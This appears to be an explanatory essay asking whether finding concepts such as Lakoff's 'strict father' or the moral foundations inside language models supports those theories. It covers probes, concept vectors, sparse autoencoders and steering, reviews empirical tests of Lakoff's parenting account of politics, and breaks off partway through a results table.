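# Does finding a theory's concepts in a language model confirm the theory or only show that people write about it?

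## What does it mean to find a theory's concept in a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text, and interpretability researchers study what goes on inside it. Some have recently searched these models for the categories of social and psychological theories. Asghari and Nenno (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, searched for the "strict father" and the "nurturant parent", the ideals of parenting that, according to the linguist George Lakoff, conservatives and liberals respectively apply to the nation. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, searched 14 models for the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness and authority. Both teams found the categories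 they searched for. Yu and colleagues also see the separability of the categories inside the models as "computational support" for theories on which morality has several parts, as against theories that reduce it to harm.

The worry about that last step is that the models learned from text that includes a great deal of writing about these theories. How serious this worry is depends on what "finding" a concept involves, which depends on how the models learn.

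### Learning by prediction

A language model is first trained on an enormous collection of mostly human writing, such as fiction, news, forums and conversations. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and moves on to the next stretch. Developers later train the model further to act as a helpful assistant, but Yu and colleagues found that the moral categories already appear in models that have had only the first stage of training.

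Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that research on the insides of language models has made it hard to believe that they do little more than count which words follow which. Their example is the Golden Gate Bridge. Writers in hundreds of languages call it San Francisco's most famous landmark, or the orange bridge in SF. A model will predict what comes next much better if all these descriptions lead to one shared internal state, so training favours parameters that produce one. The same reasoning applies to states of mind. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out that a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one. A model that registers the frustration therefore has a better chance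 of predicting the customer's next sentence.

A language model computes in successive layers, and at each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, typically thousands of numbers long. These lists are the model's internal state, and each one is a representation of the text at that point. They are opaque to human readers, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) observes, so researchers need tools to interpret them. Most of these tools assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, and that the further a representation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field,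 finds good support for the claim that some concepts are represented this way. The stronger claim that all concepts are is false for at least some models.

### Four instruments

The probe is the oldest of these tools. A researcher labels texts by whether they contain the concept, runs them through the model, records the model's internal representations, and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from those representations. If the classifier succeeds on texts it wasn't trained on, the representations contain information about the concept.

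Finding a concept with a probe is a modest result. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can find only concepts that somebody already thought to look for, and that it can succeed on information the model never uses. A probe can also pick up accidental features of the labelled texts. Sofroniew and colleagues trained one to tell which of 15 emotions a speaker in a dialogue was feeling. When the speaker was hiding the emotion, the probe was right 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest responses had little discernible emotional content, and they suspect that the probe had learned quirks of their dialogues. Controls matter for this reason, and also because probes and related methods can give plausible-looking results even on networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing, as Méloux, Dirupo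 and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

A concept vector needs labelled texts too, but no classifier. Writing h for the internal representation of a text, the vector is a difference of two averages:

v = (average of h over texts with the concept) − (average of h over texts without it)

Researchers usually rescale v to length 1. To score a new text, they multiply each number in its representation by the matching number in v and add up the results.

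Suppose a model's representations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two stories about a stern father give (5, 4) and (7, 6), which average to (6, 5). Two weather reports give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the rescaled vector (0.8, 0.6). A new text at (6, 3) scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.6, which is closer to the stories' average score of 7.8 than to the weather reports' 2.8, so the text seems to be about a stern father.

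If we replace the weather reports with two stories about indulgent fathers, at (5, 1) and (7, 1), their average is (6, 1), the difference becomes (0, 4), and the rescaled vector is (0, 1). The first number is now zero because it recorded only that the text was about a father. A researcher might well have published the earlier vector under the name "strict father", although it mostly measured whether a text was about a father.

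Researchers therefore choose their comparison texts carefully. Yu and colleagues contrast each moral foundation with the other foundations or with breaches of social convention. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the representations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed from each resulting vector the directions along which emotionally neutral transcripts varied most, but they still expect some contamination to remain. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on hundreds of concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Taking the difference of averages, though it looks crude, was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a given concept.

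It did better there than the sparse autoencoder, a more elaborate instrument that starts from the other end, without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that has to rebuild each internal representation from a large stock of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each f is the strength of the corresponding feature, and b is a constant. For any text, almost all the f's are zero. In the two-number example, suppose the stock of directions is (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). A text at (8, 6) could be described as 8 of the first direction plus 6 of the second, or as 10 of the third. The training favours the second description because it uses fewer active features. Researchers try to work out what a feature stands for only after training, usually by reading the passages in which it is most active.

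A strict-father feature found this way would be somewhat more impressive than a successful probe, because nobody specified in advance what the autoencoder should find. In practice, though, researchers tend to use the theory when they choose among the features. Yu and colleagues pick those whose directions lie closest to the concept vectors they had already built from the theory's categories. Autoencoders also lose information when they reconstruct a model's internal representations. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced internal representations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder, and the model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

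Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons, a network's basic units, seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. That premise is now in dispute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. The dispute matters little for social theories, because a strict-father neuron would raise the same doubts about its origin as a strict-father feature.

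Steering is the one instrument of the four that intervenes. The researcher adds a multiple of the concept vector to the internal representation while the model is running, and lets the computation go on from the altered numbers:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A text at (2, 1) scores 2.2 on the first vector of the example, (0.8, 0.6). Adding 5 times that vector moves the text to (6, 4), which scores 7.2, well inside the stern-father range. If the model then starts writing about discipline and obedience, the direction affects its output. In a variant that Beckmann and Queloz recount, Anthropic researchers held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

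Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned its choices into chess-style ratings. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rate high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to rate low. This correlation could have been a coincidence, but steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

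Steering can supply the causal evidence that a probe lacks, but that evidence is only about what causes the model's output. A model that had learned only how people write about strict fathers would still need some internal state to produce such writing, and steering along the corresponding direction would work just as well.

### Concepts and claims

"Strict father" is a concept, a category that applies to some people and stories and not to others. Someone can have this concept without accepting the claim, which could be false, that conservatives reason about the nation as a strict father's family. Similarly, a historian of chemistry can explain phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from burning things, and can say what a believer would have predicted about a candle under a glass jar, without believing that phlogiston exists. A language model would need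 a representation of phlogiston to predict histories of chemistry well, so finding one in the model would not be evidence that phlogiston is real.

Beckmann and Queloz draw a related distinction between two kinds of understanding in models. Conceptual understanding brings many descriptions of a thing under one feature, while state-of-the-world understanding connects features with one another, such as Michael Jordan with basketball player. Most reports of a located concept concern the first kind. A researcher could go further and show, for example, that the strict-father direction becomes active when the model processes conservative speeches, or that steering along it shifts the model's stated views on taxation. This would be more interesting because a link between features has the form of a claim. But models learn such links from what people write, and plenty of people have written that conservatives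 think like strict fathers. Models presumably link phlogiston to burning too, even though phlogiston theory is false. Whether a link supports the theory therefore depends on which texts it came from.

### Where a located concept could come from

One possible source of the concept is the structure of human thought that the theory describes, which would leave traces in what people write. If conservatives think of the nation as a family with a strict father, their arguments about welfare, crime and military spending should share assumptions and phrasing, even when the people making them have never heard of Lakoff. A model would predict these texts better with a single representation of what they share. Yu and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation when they suggest that a morality with several parts can emerge from the statistical regularities of language alone.

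A strict-father direction could also come from the ordinary meanings of the words. English had "strict" and "father" long before anyone applied them to party politics, and any competent speaker knows that strict fathers make rules and punish children who break them. A model that handles these words well would have such a direction even if Lakoff had never written about politics.

Work on emotions shows how much word meaning alone might explain. Psychologists often arrange emotions in a circle with two axes, valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (intense or calm). *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes such a circle inside a language model, built from 211,225 text samples with emotion labels. Sofroniew and colleagues also found the two axes. Their emotion vectors' positions on the first correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and positions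 on the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. They were not particularly surprised, and they expect that a simple embedding model, a much cruder program that turns words or passages into lists of numbers, might show similar structure when given their stories or even just the emotion words. If so, the circle largely reflects vocabulary, though vocabulary may itself be shaped by how people feel. The vectors also respond to more than emotional words. When the researchers kept a message about taking Tylenol nearly constant and raised the dose to a dangerous level, the representation of fear grew stronger. The vector responds to the meaning of the situation, but any reader of English could still understand that meaning without a theory of emotion.

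The remaining candidate is the theory's own discourse, meaning everything that presents the theory, discusses it or was influenced by it, including Lakoff's books, the textbooks that summarise them, questionnaires, opinion columns and advice to campaigners on how to frame an issue. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, note that training data limit what a model can represent, so a concept absent from the data will probably be absent from the model. But extensive discussion of a concept can lead a model to represent it whether or not the theory behind it is true. Asghari and Nenno remark that models can define the political frames in their study when asked, and attribute this to memorised information about common topics. They add that being able to define a frame is different from recognising it in a text that never names it. This is right,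 but a student who has read the textbook can often do both.

The experiment itself can also introduce discourse about the theory. When researchers build a vector from stories a model wrote, as in the emotion study, the vector captures whatever the model associates with the label. Associations with an ordinary word like "sad" come from all over the language, but many of the associations with a famous theory's technical term may come from writing about the theory.

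Training combines these sources into one set of parameters, even when they are as different as a conservative senator's speech, a novel about a harsh childhood and a political psychology syllabus. The four instruments examine the finished representation, which has no record of the documents that shaped it. When researchers find "strict father" or "authority" in a model, they still need to find out how much of the result depends on people thinking as the theory describes, and how much would have come from word meanings and writing about the theory anyway.

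## Has the parenting account of politics held up in tests on people?

A language model can contain a "strict father" direction whether or not conservatives think like strict fathers. Researchers have to study people to learn how conservatives and liberals think, and since the mid-2000s they have tested Lakoff's account with surveys, life stories and experiments. Some parts of the account have held up much better than others.

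### Lakoff's claims

*Metaphor, Morality, and Politics* (Lakoff, 1995), a short early version of the book *Moral Politics* (1996), asks why certain political opinions go together. For example, people who oppose abortion often favour the death penalty, and conservatives who want to cut budgets will still pay for more prisons. Lakoff answers that people on both sides understand the nation as a family, with the government as the parent and the citizens as the children, but have different kinds of family in mind.

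The strict father believes that the world is dangerous and that children have to learn self-discipline. He sets the rules, punishes disobedience, and leaves his children to succeed or fail on their own once they grow up. In the nurturant parent's family, children become responsible because their parents care for and empathise with them, and the children obey out of love and respect, not fear.

Political opinions then follow from ideas about the family. A strict father would spoil his children by giving them things they hadn't earned, so conservatives see welfare programmes as immoral. They resent a meddling government the way grown children resent a parent who keeps meddling in their lives. A nurturant parent protects children from dangerous toys and from pesticides in their food, so liberals want the government to regulate business.

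This account, which its supporters call Moral Politics Theory, contains four claims that could be true or false separately:

1. People hold two ideals of the family, each of them a coherent set of beliefs.
2. The two ideals are opposed.
3. Conservatives favour the strict father and liberals favour the nurturant parent.
4. People carry these ideals into politics through a metaphor in which the nation is a family.

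The last claim is causal, so it would be false if conservatives merely happened to like strict parenting, or if being conservative led them to like it.

Lakoff calls strict father and nurturant parent morality "diametrically opposed", but he also writes that everybody uses both sets of moral metaphors and that liberals and conservatives differ in which they put first. He allows that a person may be a strict father at home and a nurturant parent in politics, or the reverse. These qualifications are sensible, but they make the theory harder to refute, because a liberal who believes in strict parenting is no longer a counterexample.

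Wehling (2013) explains in *A Nation Under Joint Custody* that Lakoff derived the two ideals from the public speech of American politicians, so finding them again in politicians' speech shows fairly little. The results are also uneven. In one count that Wehling cites, from the 2000 presidential debates, George W. Bush used 296 expressions that fitted the strict father ideal, and Al Gore used 80. But they used nearly the same number that fitted the nurturant parent ideal, 241 for Gore and 221 for Bush.

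Later speeches have a further problem as evidence, because politicians had begun to read Lakoff. His book *Don't Think of an Elephant!* became a bestseller, senior Democrats including Hillary Clinton sought his advice, and Nancy Pelosi said that his ideas had "forever changed" how Democrats in the House of Representatives thought about politics. A Democrat who sounds like a nurturant parent may therefore be following Lakoff's advice. Strategists embraced the theory before there was much evidence for it. In 2005 the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, whom Wehling quotes, called it "a tantalizing theory rather than a demonstrated conclusion".

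### Two ideals, but not opposites

Wehling, whose dissertation Lakoff co-supervised, and her collaborators developed a questionnaire to measure the two ideals. It asks people how strongly they agree with statements about parenting, 15 for the strict father and 14 for the nurturant parent. One strict-father statement is that raising a child right takes "tough love", and one nurturant-parent statement is that nurturing children takes empathy.

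If an ideal is a coherent set of beliefs, people who agree with one of its statements should tend to agree with the rest. Psychologists measure this with a reliability score, which is near 0 when the answers are unrelated and near 1 when they rise and fall together. They usually hope for at least 0.7. In *A moral house divided*, Feinberg and Wehling (2018) used a scale from the same line of research and obtained 0.85 for each ideal among 201 people recruited online. *Measuring Moral Politics* (Feinberg, Wehling and colleagues, 2020) describes the scale in full. Some of this consistency is unsurprising, since the researchers wrote each set of statements to express a single outlook, but the scores could still have been low.

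The claim that the two ideals are opposed has held up less well. Feinberg and Wehling found a correlation of 0.00 between people's scores on the strict-father and nurturant-parent scales. If the ideals were opposed, people who agreed strongly with the strict-father statements would tend to reject the nurturant-parent ones, and the correlation would be clearly negative. A correlation of −1 means one score falls whenever the other rises, 0 means the scores are unrelated, and +1 means they rise together.

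Miles and Vaisey (2015), in *Morality and politics*, analysed a nationally representative survey of 1,508 American adults that included short, four-statement versions of the strict father and nurturant parent scales. The correlation between the scales was +0.20, so people who liked one ideal liked the other slightly more than average. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 5.22 for the strict father and 5.28 for the nurturant parent, which means the typical American favoured both.

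The short nurturant-parent scale was a poor instrument, with a reliability of only 0.48, against 0.78 for the strict father. One might hope that this explains the missing opposition, but random error doesn't turn a negative correlation into a positive one. It pulls correlations of either sign towards zero, roughly according to this formula:

measured correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of one scale × reliability of the other)

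The square root of 0.78 × 0.48 is about 0.61, so correcting the measured correlation of 0.20 for the poor scale gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.33, which is further from what Lakoff would predict.

A different kind of error could be hiding some opposition. Some people agree with almost any survey statement, and their answers raise the correlation between two such scales. Without them, Miles and Vaisey's figure might have been zero or mildly negative, but it is hard to believe it would have been anywhere near −1.

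Supporters of the theory have more or less accepted this. Wehling describes the ideals as independent and treats people who endorse both as a separate type, which she calls "biconceptual". They made up 24% of participants in three of her studies and 32% in two others. The ideals are still opposed in Lakoff's claim that a conservative who values both strictness and nurturance will put strictness first when they conflict. Agreement scales can't settle whether that is true, because participants don't have to choose between the two. In another of Feinberg and Wehling's samples, though, conservatives gave the strict-father statements an average of 4.90 out of 7 and the nurturant-parent statements 5.21. This hints that strictness didn't come first for them, although the nurturant statements may simply be easier to agree with.

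### Does each ideal have a political side?

*Competing Visions of Parental Roles and Ideological Constraint* (Barker and Tinnick, 2006) was an early test of the link with politics. It used the 2000 National Election Study, a large survey of Americans. The survey wasn't designed to test Lakoff's theory, but it asked which quality was more important for a child to have: independence or respect for elders, curiosity or good manners, being considerate or being well behaved.

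According to Wehling's summary, people who preferred respectful, well-mannered and well-behaved children held more conservative views, and those who preferred the other three qualities held more liberal ones. This remained true after Barker and Tinnick controlled for demographics and measures of authoritarianism and moral tolerance. People with the strongest opinions about children were also the most consistently liberal or conservative.

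This is good evidence that people's views about children are correlated with their political views, but weaker evidence for Lakoff's two ideals in particular. Wehling, who has reason to welcome the result, objects that independence is close to self-reliance, which a strict father values, and that none of the questions is about how parents should behave. Respondents also had to choose between qualities, so those who valued both manners and curiosity could not say so. Such a survey will show two opposed camps even if most people want their children to have all six qualities.

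The later scales avoid the forced choice, and with them the link is modest. Among Feinberg and Wehling's 201 participants, scores for the strict father correlated at −0.20 with progressive political views, and scores for the nurturant parent at +0.26. Both correlations are in the direction Lakoff predicted. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other can account for, and since the two ideals were uncorrelated here, their shares can be added:

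0.20² + 0.26² ≈ 0.11

Together, the two parenting ideals accounted for about a tenth of the variation in people's politics. That is respectable by the standards of social psychology, but small for a theory meant to explain why conservatives and liberals hold the sets of opinions they do.

Miles and Vaisey tested how much the parenting ideals add to what other theories already explain. They compared 19 moral measures from four research traditions, including belief in moral absolutes, the five moral foundations, and ten basic values such as tradition and security. They measured conservatism by averaging people's party loyalty with where they placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. Together, the 19 measures accounted for 33% of the variation in conservatism, and demographic facts such as race, age, income and religion accounted for 21%.

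The researchers put all the moral measures into one regression, where each measure's coefficient is the change in conservatism, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in that measure while the others stay the same. The coefficient for the strict father was 0.08, which was marginally significant, and the coefficient for the nurturant parent was −0.08, which wasn't significant. Universalism, a value that includes equal treatment and care for nature, had a coefficient of −0.23, and moral absolutism had one of 0.18.

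This result deserves little weight for the nurturant parent. A scale with a reliability of 0.48 can show only about 69% of a true correlation (the square root of 0.48), even when the other variable is measured perfectly, and overlap with other measures can reduce its coefficient further. The coefficient of −0.08 also has a standard error of 0.06, so the data are compatible with anything from about −0.20 to +0.04. It would be wrong to conclude from this that ideals of nurturance make no separate difference.

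But poor measurement is only a partial excuse. Wehling and her colleagues had supplied the parenting scales themselves, and the survey's organisers had asked all the contributing scholars to shorten their measures. The scale for care, one of the moral foundations, had a reliability of just 0.50, and its coefficient was still −0.20. (That comparison isn't quite clean. The respondents had never answered the version of the moral foundations questionnaire that Miles and Vaisey used, so the researchers estimated their scores with the help of another national survey.)

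The strict-father scale had a small coefficient even though it was reliable enough. Miles and Vaisey also looked for broader concerns that several of their measures might share. One of these, which they call Order, draws on conformity, tradition, religious authority, purity, security and the strict father. It was the best predictor of conservatism they found, with a coefficient of 0.37. The strict-father scale is therefore associated with conservatism, but its own coefficient is small because the association comes mostly from what it shares with the other measures in Order.

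Lakoff could reply that he would expect this result. If the strict father ideal is the source of conservatives' respect for tradition and authority, then holding those two constant removes most of the ideal's effect. That is a fair reply, but the opposite explanation fits the results equally well: some people want order everywhere, including in families. Miles and Vaisey note that their Order factor closely resembles right-wing authoritarianism, an older concept in political psychology.

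One detail favours Lakoff. Of the four strict-father statements, the one about discipline building a child's character best predicted conservatism after everything else was taken into account. The statements about obedience and talking back predicted almost nothing. In Lakoff's account, conservatives value strictness because it produces self-discipline, not simple submission to a parent.

### Parenting received and parenting admired

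Several well-known tests of the theory instead examined how people's own parents had raised them. For *Parenting and Politics*, Janoff-Bulman, Carnes and Sheikh (2014) surveyed 191 students at an American university and then another 280. The students described how restrictive each parent had been (whether they scolded a lot, for instance, or thought children should be seen and not heard) and how nurturant (whether they comforted a frightened child or reasoned with a naughty one).

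Restrictive parenting was weakly correlated with conservatism, at 0.15 in the first group and 0.12 in the second, which amounts to about 2% or less of the variation in the students' politics. Mothers' restrictiveness mattered about as much as fathers'. Nurturant parenting had no detectable connection with liberalism in either group. The researchers suggest that nearly all the students may have had nurturant parents, or wish to remember them that way, which would leave too little variation to detect a link. They also suggest that liberals and conservatives may be equally warm towards their families and differ in how far their sympathy extends to strangers.

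The students' memories are a weak point in this evidence. In the first study, 103 mothers filled in the questionnaire about themselves, and they described themselves as more nurturant and less restrictive than their children had. The mothers' and children's ratings of the mothers' restrictiveness correlated at only 0.26, and the mothers' ratings of themselves didn't predict their children's politics. These results may not mean much, because the mothers who replied were a small and unusually lenient group. But conservative students may remember their parents as stricter than they were, or may describe the same parents differently than other students would.

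Life stories show a similar imbalance. McAdams, Albaugh and colleagues (2008), in *Family metaphors and moral intuitions*, interviewed 128 religious and politically active adults and analysed 12 key scenes from each person's life. Conservatives tended to describe authority figures who strictly enforced moral rules, and they drew lessons about self-discipline. One, in Wehling's retelling, remembered his father spanking him for stealing money from his mother's purse. Liberals drew more lessons about empathy and openness, as Lakoff would expect, but they were no more likely than conservatives to describe nurturant authority figures.

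Defenders of the theory can answer that it concerns the parenting people admire, which may differ from the parenting they received. Wehling points out that someone from a strict family may reject strictness, and that people can pick up ideals of family life from friends, schools or the wider culture. On this view, the students in Janoff-Bulman and colleagues' study could have had equally nurturant parents and still disagreed about what an ideal parent does.

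The answer is legitimate, and it protects the claim about ideals from the null results on nurturant upbringing. But the theory appealed partly because it held that a child's first experience of authority, at home, would become the model for thinking about governments later. Lakoff speculated in 1995 that conservative anger at government might be the anger of insecure children from strict homes. If upbringing has little to do with a person's ideal, this part of the theory loses its support, and the ideal begins to look like one political value among others.

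Upbringing does seem to be related to politics, however. Janoff-Bulman and colleagues summarise a study that followed American children from birth to age 18. If parents held authoritarian attitudes when their child was one month old, the child was more likely to be conservative 17 years later. The study also found a link between nurturance and liberalism. The researchers had questioned the parents at the time rather than years later, so faulty memory can't explain this.

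But neither this study nor the student surveys took account of the parents' own politics. Conservative parents may be stricter and also pass on their conservatism in some other way, such as by talking about politics at dinner. Genes could contribute too, and Wehling cites research that attributes up to half of the variation in ideology to them. So a child could grow up conservative in a strict home without ever treating the nation as a family.

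### Experiments on the metaphor

Feinberg and Wehling ran experiments because surveys cannot show that ideals of parenting cause political opinions. Their experiments are the most direct support the theory has. In the first study, people chose between strictness and nurturance as a general approach to parenting. Some then read about a healthy baby who won't stop crying at night, decided whether to pick him up or let him cry himself to sleep, and explained their decision. The others wrote about an ordinary day. Everyone then answered what looked like a separate survey about politics.

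If parenting ideals drive political opinions, thinking about the baby should widen the political gap between strict and nurturant participants, and it appeared to do so. On a 1-to-5 scale of how much the government should do for its citizens, the gap was 0.48 points among participants who had written about an ordinary day and 1.21 among those who had thought about the baby. A second study replaced the baby with twin sisters who worked equally hard at their chores, although one earned less because of an attention deficit. Participants decided whether to make up the difference. The political gap was 0.27 points without the story and 0.92 with it.

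These are large shifts for a few minutes' reflection, and the way Feinberg and Wehling selected participants may explain part of them. They dropped people who chose one approach in general but the other in the story, such as someone who favoured strictness but would pick up the baby. This reduced the first sample from 405 to 304 and the second from 572 to 458. On the procedure they describe, only people given the story could contradict themselves this way, so only they could be dropped.

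Suppose the story changed nobody's opinions. The comparison group would still include half-hearted strict parents who would comfort a crying baby, but the story group would exclude them. If half-hearted strict parents are also half-hearted conservatives, the story group would look more polarised just because its moderates were removed. Feinberg and Wehling's supplement reports analyses that include these participants, but their headline results come from the reduced samples.

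The same problem affects Feinberg and Wehling's third study, which they designed to rule out other explanations, such as that the stories had put people in a strict or kind frame of mind and the family played no special role. They reversed the order, so participants first defended a conservative or progressive policy on poverty and then answered questions about parenting. Participants' views on parenting didn't become more extreme, which the researchers take as evidence that influence runs from family to politics and not back. But they dropped only about a tenth of the participants this time, compared with a quarter in the first study and a fifth in the second. If dropping people helped to create the earlier effects, one would expect a smaller effect here.

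An older experiment by Cha and Schwarz avoids the reversal but still raises the worry about frames of mind. As Wehling describes it, participants saw a list of traits that children might have. Those who saw strict-father traits, such as hard work and respect for authority, later judged welfare recipients more harshly than those who saw nurturant traits, such as empathy and helpfulness. Reading about hard work might have that effect even without any reference to parenting.

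Feinberg and Wehling's last two studies tested the metaphor itself. In the first, they asked 201 people how much they thought of the nation as a family. Parenting ideals predicted politics more strongly among people who embraced the comparison than among those who didn't (slopes of 0.35 and 0.14). The researchers also wanted to show that parenting ideals lead to ideals of society, which lead to political opinions. They measured ideals of society by rewriting their parenting questionnaire, with "citizens" in place of "children" and "the government" in place of "parents". The two versions correlated strongly, at 0.58 for strictness and 0.69 for nurturance. Some of that correlation must come from asking people nearly the same questions twice.

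The final study is the best of the five, because the researchers assigned 600 people to conditions and didn't drop the inconsistent ones. Half of the participants read that the nation is very much like a family and listed ways this is true. The others read that the comparison is silly and listed ways it fails. On a 1-to-7 scale covering issues such as abortion, gay marriage and taxes, strict and nurturant participants differed by 0.98 points in the first group and 0.53 in the second.

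So the metaphor can strengthen the connection between parenting and politics. The study doesn't show whether people rely on it when no psychologist has brought it up, because every group was prompted to think about it. A gap of 0.53 remained even among participants who had just spent several minutes explaining why a nation is nothing like a family, so their views on parenting still predicted their politics. Either the metaphor works despite people's explicit opinion of it, as Lakoff would say, or something else connects their views on parenting to their politics.

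### Which comes first?

Politics may shape what people say about children. Raising children is a political subject in the United States, and partisans know roughly what their side thinks. *Red Parents, Blue Parents* reports that Democratic fathers have less authoritarian attitudes to child-rearing than Republican fathers. That could be because authoritarian fathers become Republicans, or because Republican fathers learn to value authority.

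Research that follows the same people over time can help to determine whether family ideals or political attitudes change first. Vasilopoulos and Robinson (2024) find that changes in people's attitudes to immigration come before changes in their child-rearing values, whereas according to the theory, ideals of the family should come first.

Bakker, Lelkes and Malka (2021), in *Reconsidering the Link Between Self-Reported Personality Traits and Political Preferences*, studied personality instead of child-rearing and found that personality and politics influence each other. In their experiments, a subtle reminder of politics at the start of a survey brought people's descriptions of their own personalities closer to the political views they had expressed earlier. If that can happen with something as private as personality, it can presumably happen with opinions about good manners. This is a particular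 concern for studies like Barker and Tinnick's, whose questions about children came from an election survey. It is less of a concern for Miles and Vaisey's study, because their respondents had reported their politics when they first joined the survey panel.

Other recent work continues to treat child-rearing values as a driver of partisanship, and this is plausible. Most people have views about raising children long before they have views about tax policy, and the study that began with one-month-old babies shows that parents' attitudes can predict a child's politics long before the child has political views. Feinberg and Wehling's failure to find an effect of politics on parenting is also weak evidence for this view. But it shows only that a few minutes of arguing about poverty didn't change people's ideals of parenting, and years of belonging to a party might still change them.

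People's views of parenting and their politics probably influence each other, but nobody has yet measured well how strong the influence is in each direction. Any influence of politics on parenting views is a problem for Lakoff's explanation of why certain political opinions go together, which requires the family ideal to come first. To the extent that people adopt a view of parenting because it suits their politics, that view is one of the opinions to be explained, so it can't explain why they go together.

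### A verdict on each claim

The claim that the two ideals are opposites failed in two surveys. Both used scales that supporters of the theory had developed, and neither found any sign that people who like one ideal dislike the other. Lakoff's milder claim, that the two sides differ only in their priorities, is still open. The popular idea that liberals are people who had nurturant parents also failed in the studies of students and life stories, but the study that followed children from birth supports it.

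The evidence that the ideals exist is stronger. People's answers about strictness are consistent with one another, and so are their answers about nurturance when the questionnaire is long enough. It is much less clear that the strict father is a distinct ideal of family life rather than a general liking for order applied to the family.

The association between parenting models and politics is real but modest. The evidence is stronger for the strict father model than for the nurturant parent model, whose association with politics depends heavily on which questionnaire researchers use and whether they ask about ideals or memories.

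The metaphor of the nation as a family has the least evidence relative to its importance, since it distinguishes Lakoff's theory from the common view that conservatives tend to be stricter. The only study that manipulated the metaphor without dropping participants supported it. Showing that Americans ordinarily reason about the nation this way would take much more evidence, preferably from researchers with no stake in the theory.

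## What did researchers find when they looked for that account in a model?

Asghari and Nenno assume, rather than set out to test, the part of Lakoff's theory that has the least support from studies of people. They state in their introduction that people view the nation as a family, and that beliefs about parenting therefore inform political views. They wanted to find out how fluently language models handle "frames", Lakoff's word for the mental structures through which people see the world, and where in a model such frames are located. They call the study exploratory and never claim that it shows Lakoff is right. Whether a reader could draw that conclusion anyway depends on the details of four experiments.

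Asghari and Nenno presented the work at a workshop in September 2024, so the models they used are old. Newer models would probably write better stories, but most of the difficulties below come from the study's design and would remain.

### Stories on request

The first experiment covered ten frames. Two were the strict father and the nurturant parent, and the rest included "us vs. them", "information spreads like a virus" and a frame taken from Plato's allegory of the cave. For each frame, the researchers asked GPT-4 and four small open models to write an original story, pick a Bible passage and describe a science-fiction story, each evoking the frame. The prompts included the frame's name but no explanation of it. Two people then graded 27 texts per frame, or 270 in all. They agreed 88% of the time, and a third person settled the rest.

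The graders accepted 24 of the 27 nurturant-parent texts (89%) and 19 of the 27 strict-father texts (70%). Across all ten frames, they accepted 189 of 270 texts (also 70%), so the models did no better on the strict-father frame than on the average frame. GPT-4 did best, with 90% of its texts accepted across all frames, and a small model called Vicuna did worst, with 55%.

Some of the other frames contradict each other, such as "mastery over nature" and "nature cannot be controlled". The models produced acceptable texts for each of these about two thirds of the time. If writing such texts on request were evidence that a frame describes the world correctly, these results would support both frames.

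The models did worst, at 37%, on "information follows individual dispositions". Asghari and Nenno think in retrospect that they should have called this frame "confirmation bias". They are probably right, and this shows how much the result depended on the name. A familiar phrase has many associations, without which a model or a person has to guess what it means.

The published examples suggest that the associations of "strict father" come from more than one source. In a story by Llama-2, a Mr Johnson growls at his daughter for being late to dinner and threatens to ground her for a month. Another model, Mistral, picked the proverb about sparing the rod, which is more than two thousand years older than Lakoff's book. Neither example requires knowledge of political theory. But when asked to describe a science-fiction story, Mistral invented a plot for an Iain M. Banks novel in which an artificial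 intelligence runs on a "strict father morality matrix". This plot very likely draws on writing about the theory, because "strict father morality" is Lakoff's own term.

### Recognising the frames

In the second experiment, the researchers gave texts to three Llama models and asked what percentage of each text evoked a given parenting frame. They counted answers of 80% or more. They used only texts that the graders had accepted, excluding Vicuna's, and rewrote by hand any that gave the answer away with words like "strict" or "nurturing". This left 16 strict-father texts, 20 nurturant-parent texts and 120 others.

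| Model | Strict-father texts rated strict father | Strict-father texts rated nurturant parent | Nurturant-parent texts rated nurturant parent | Nurturant-parent texts rated strict father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
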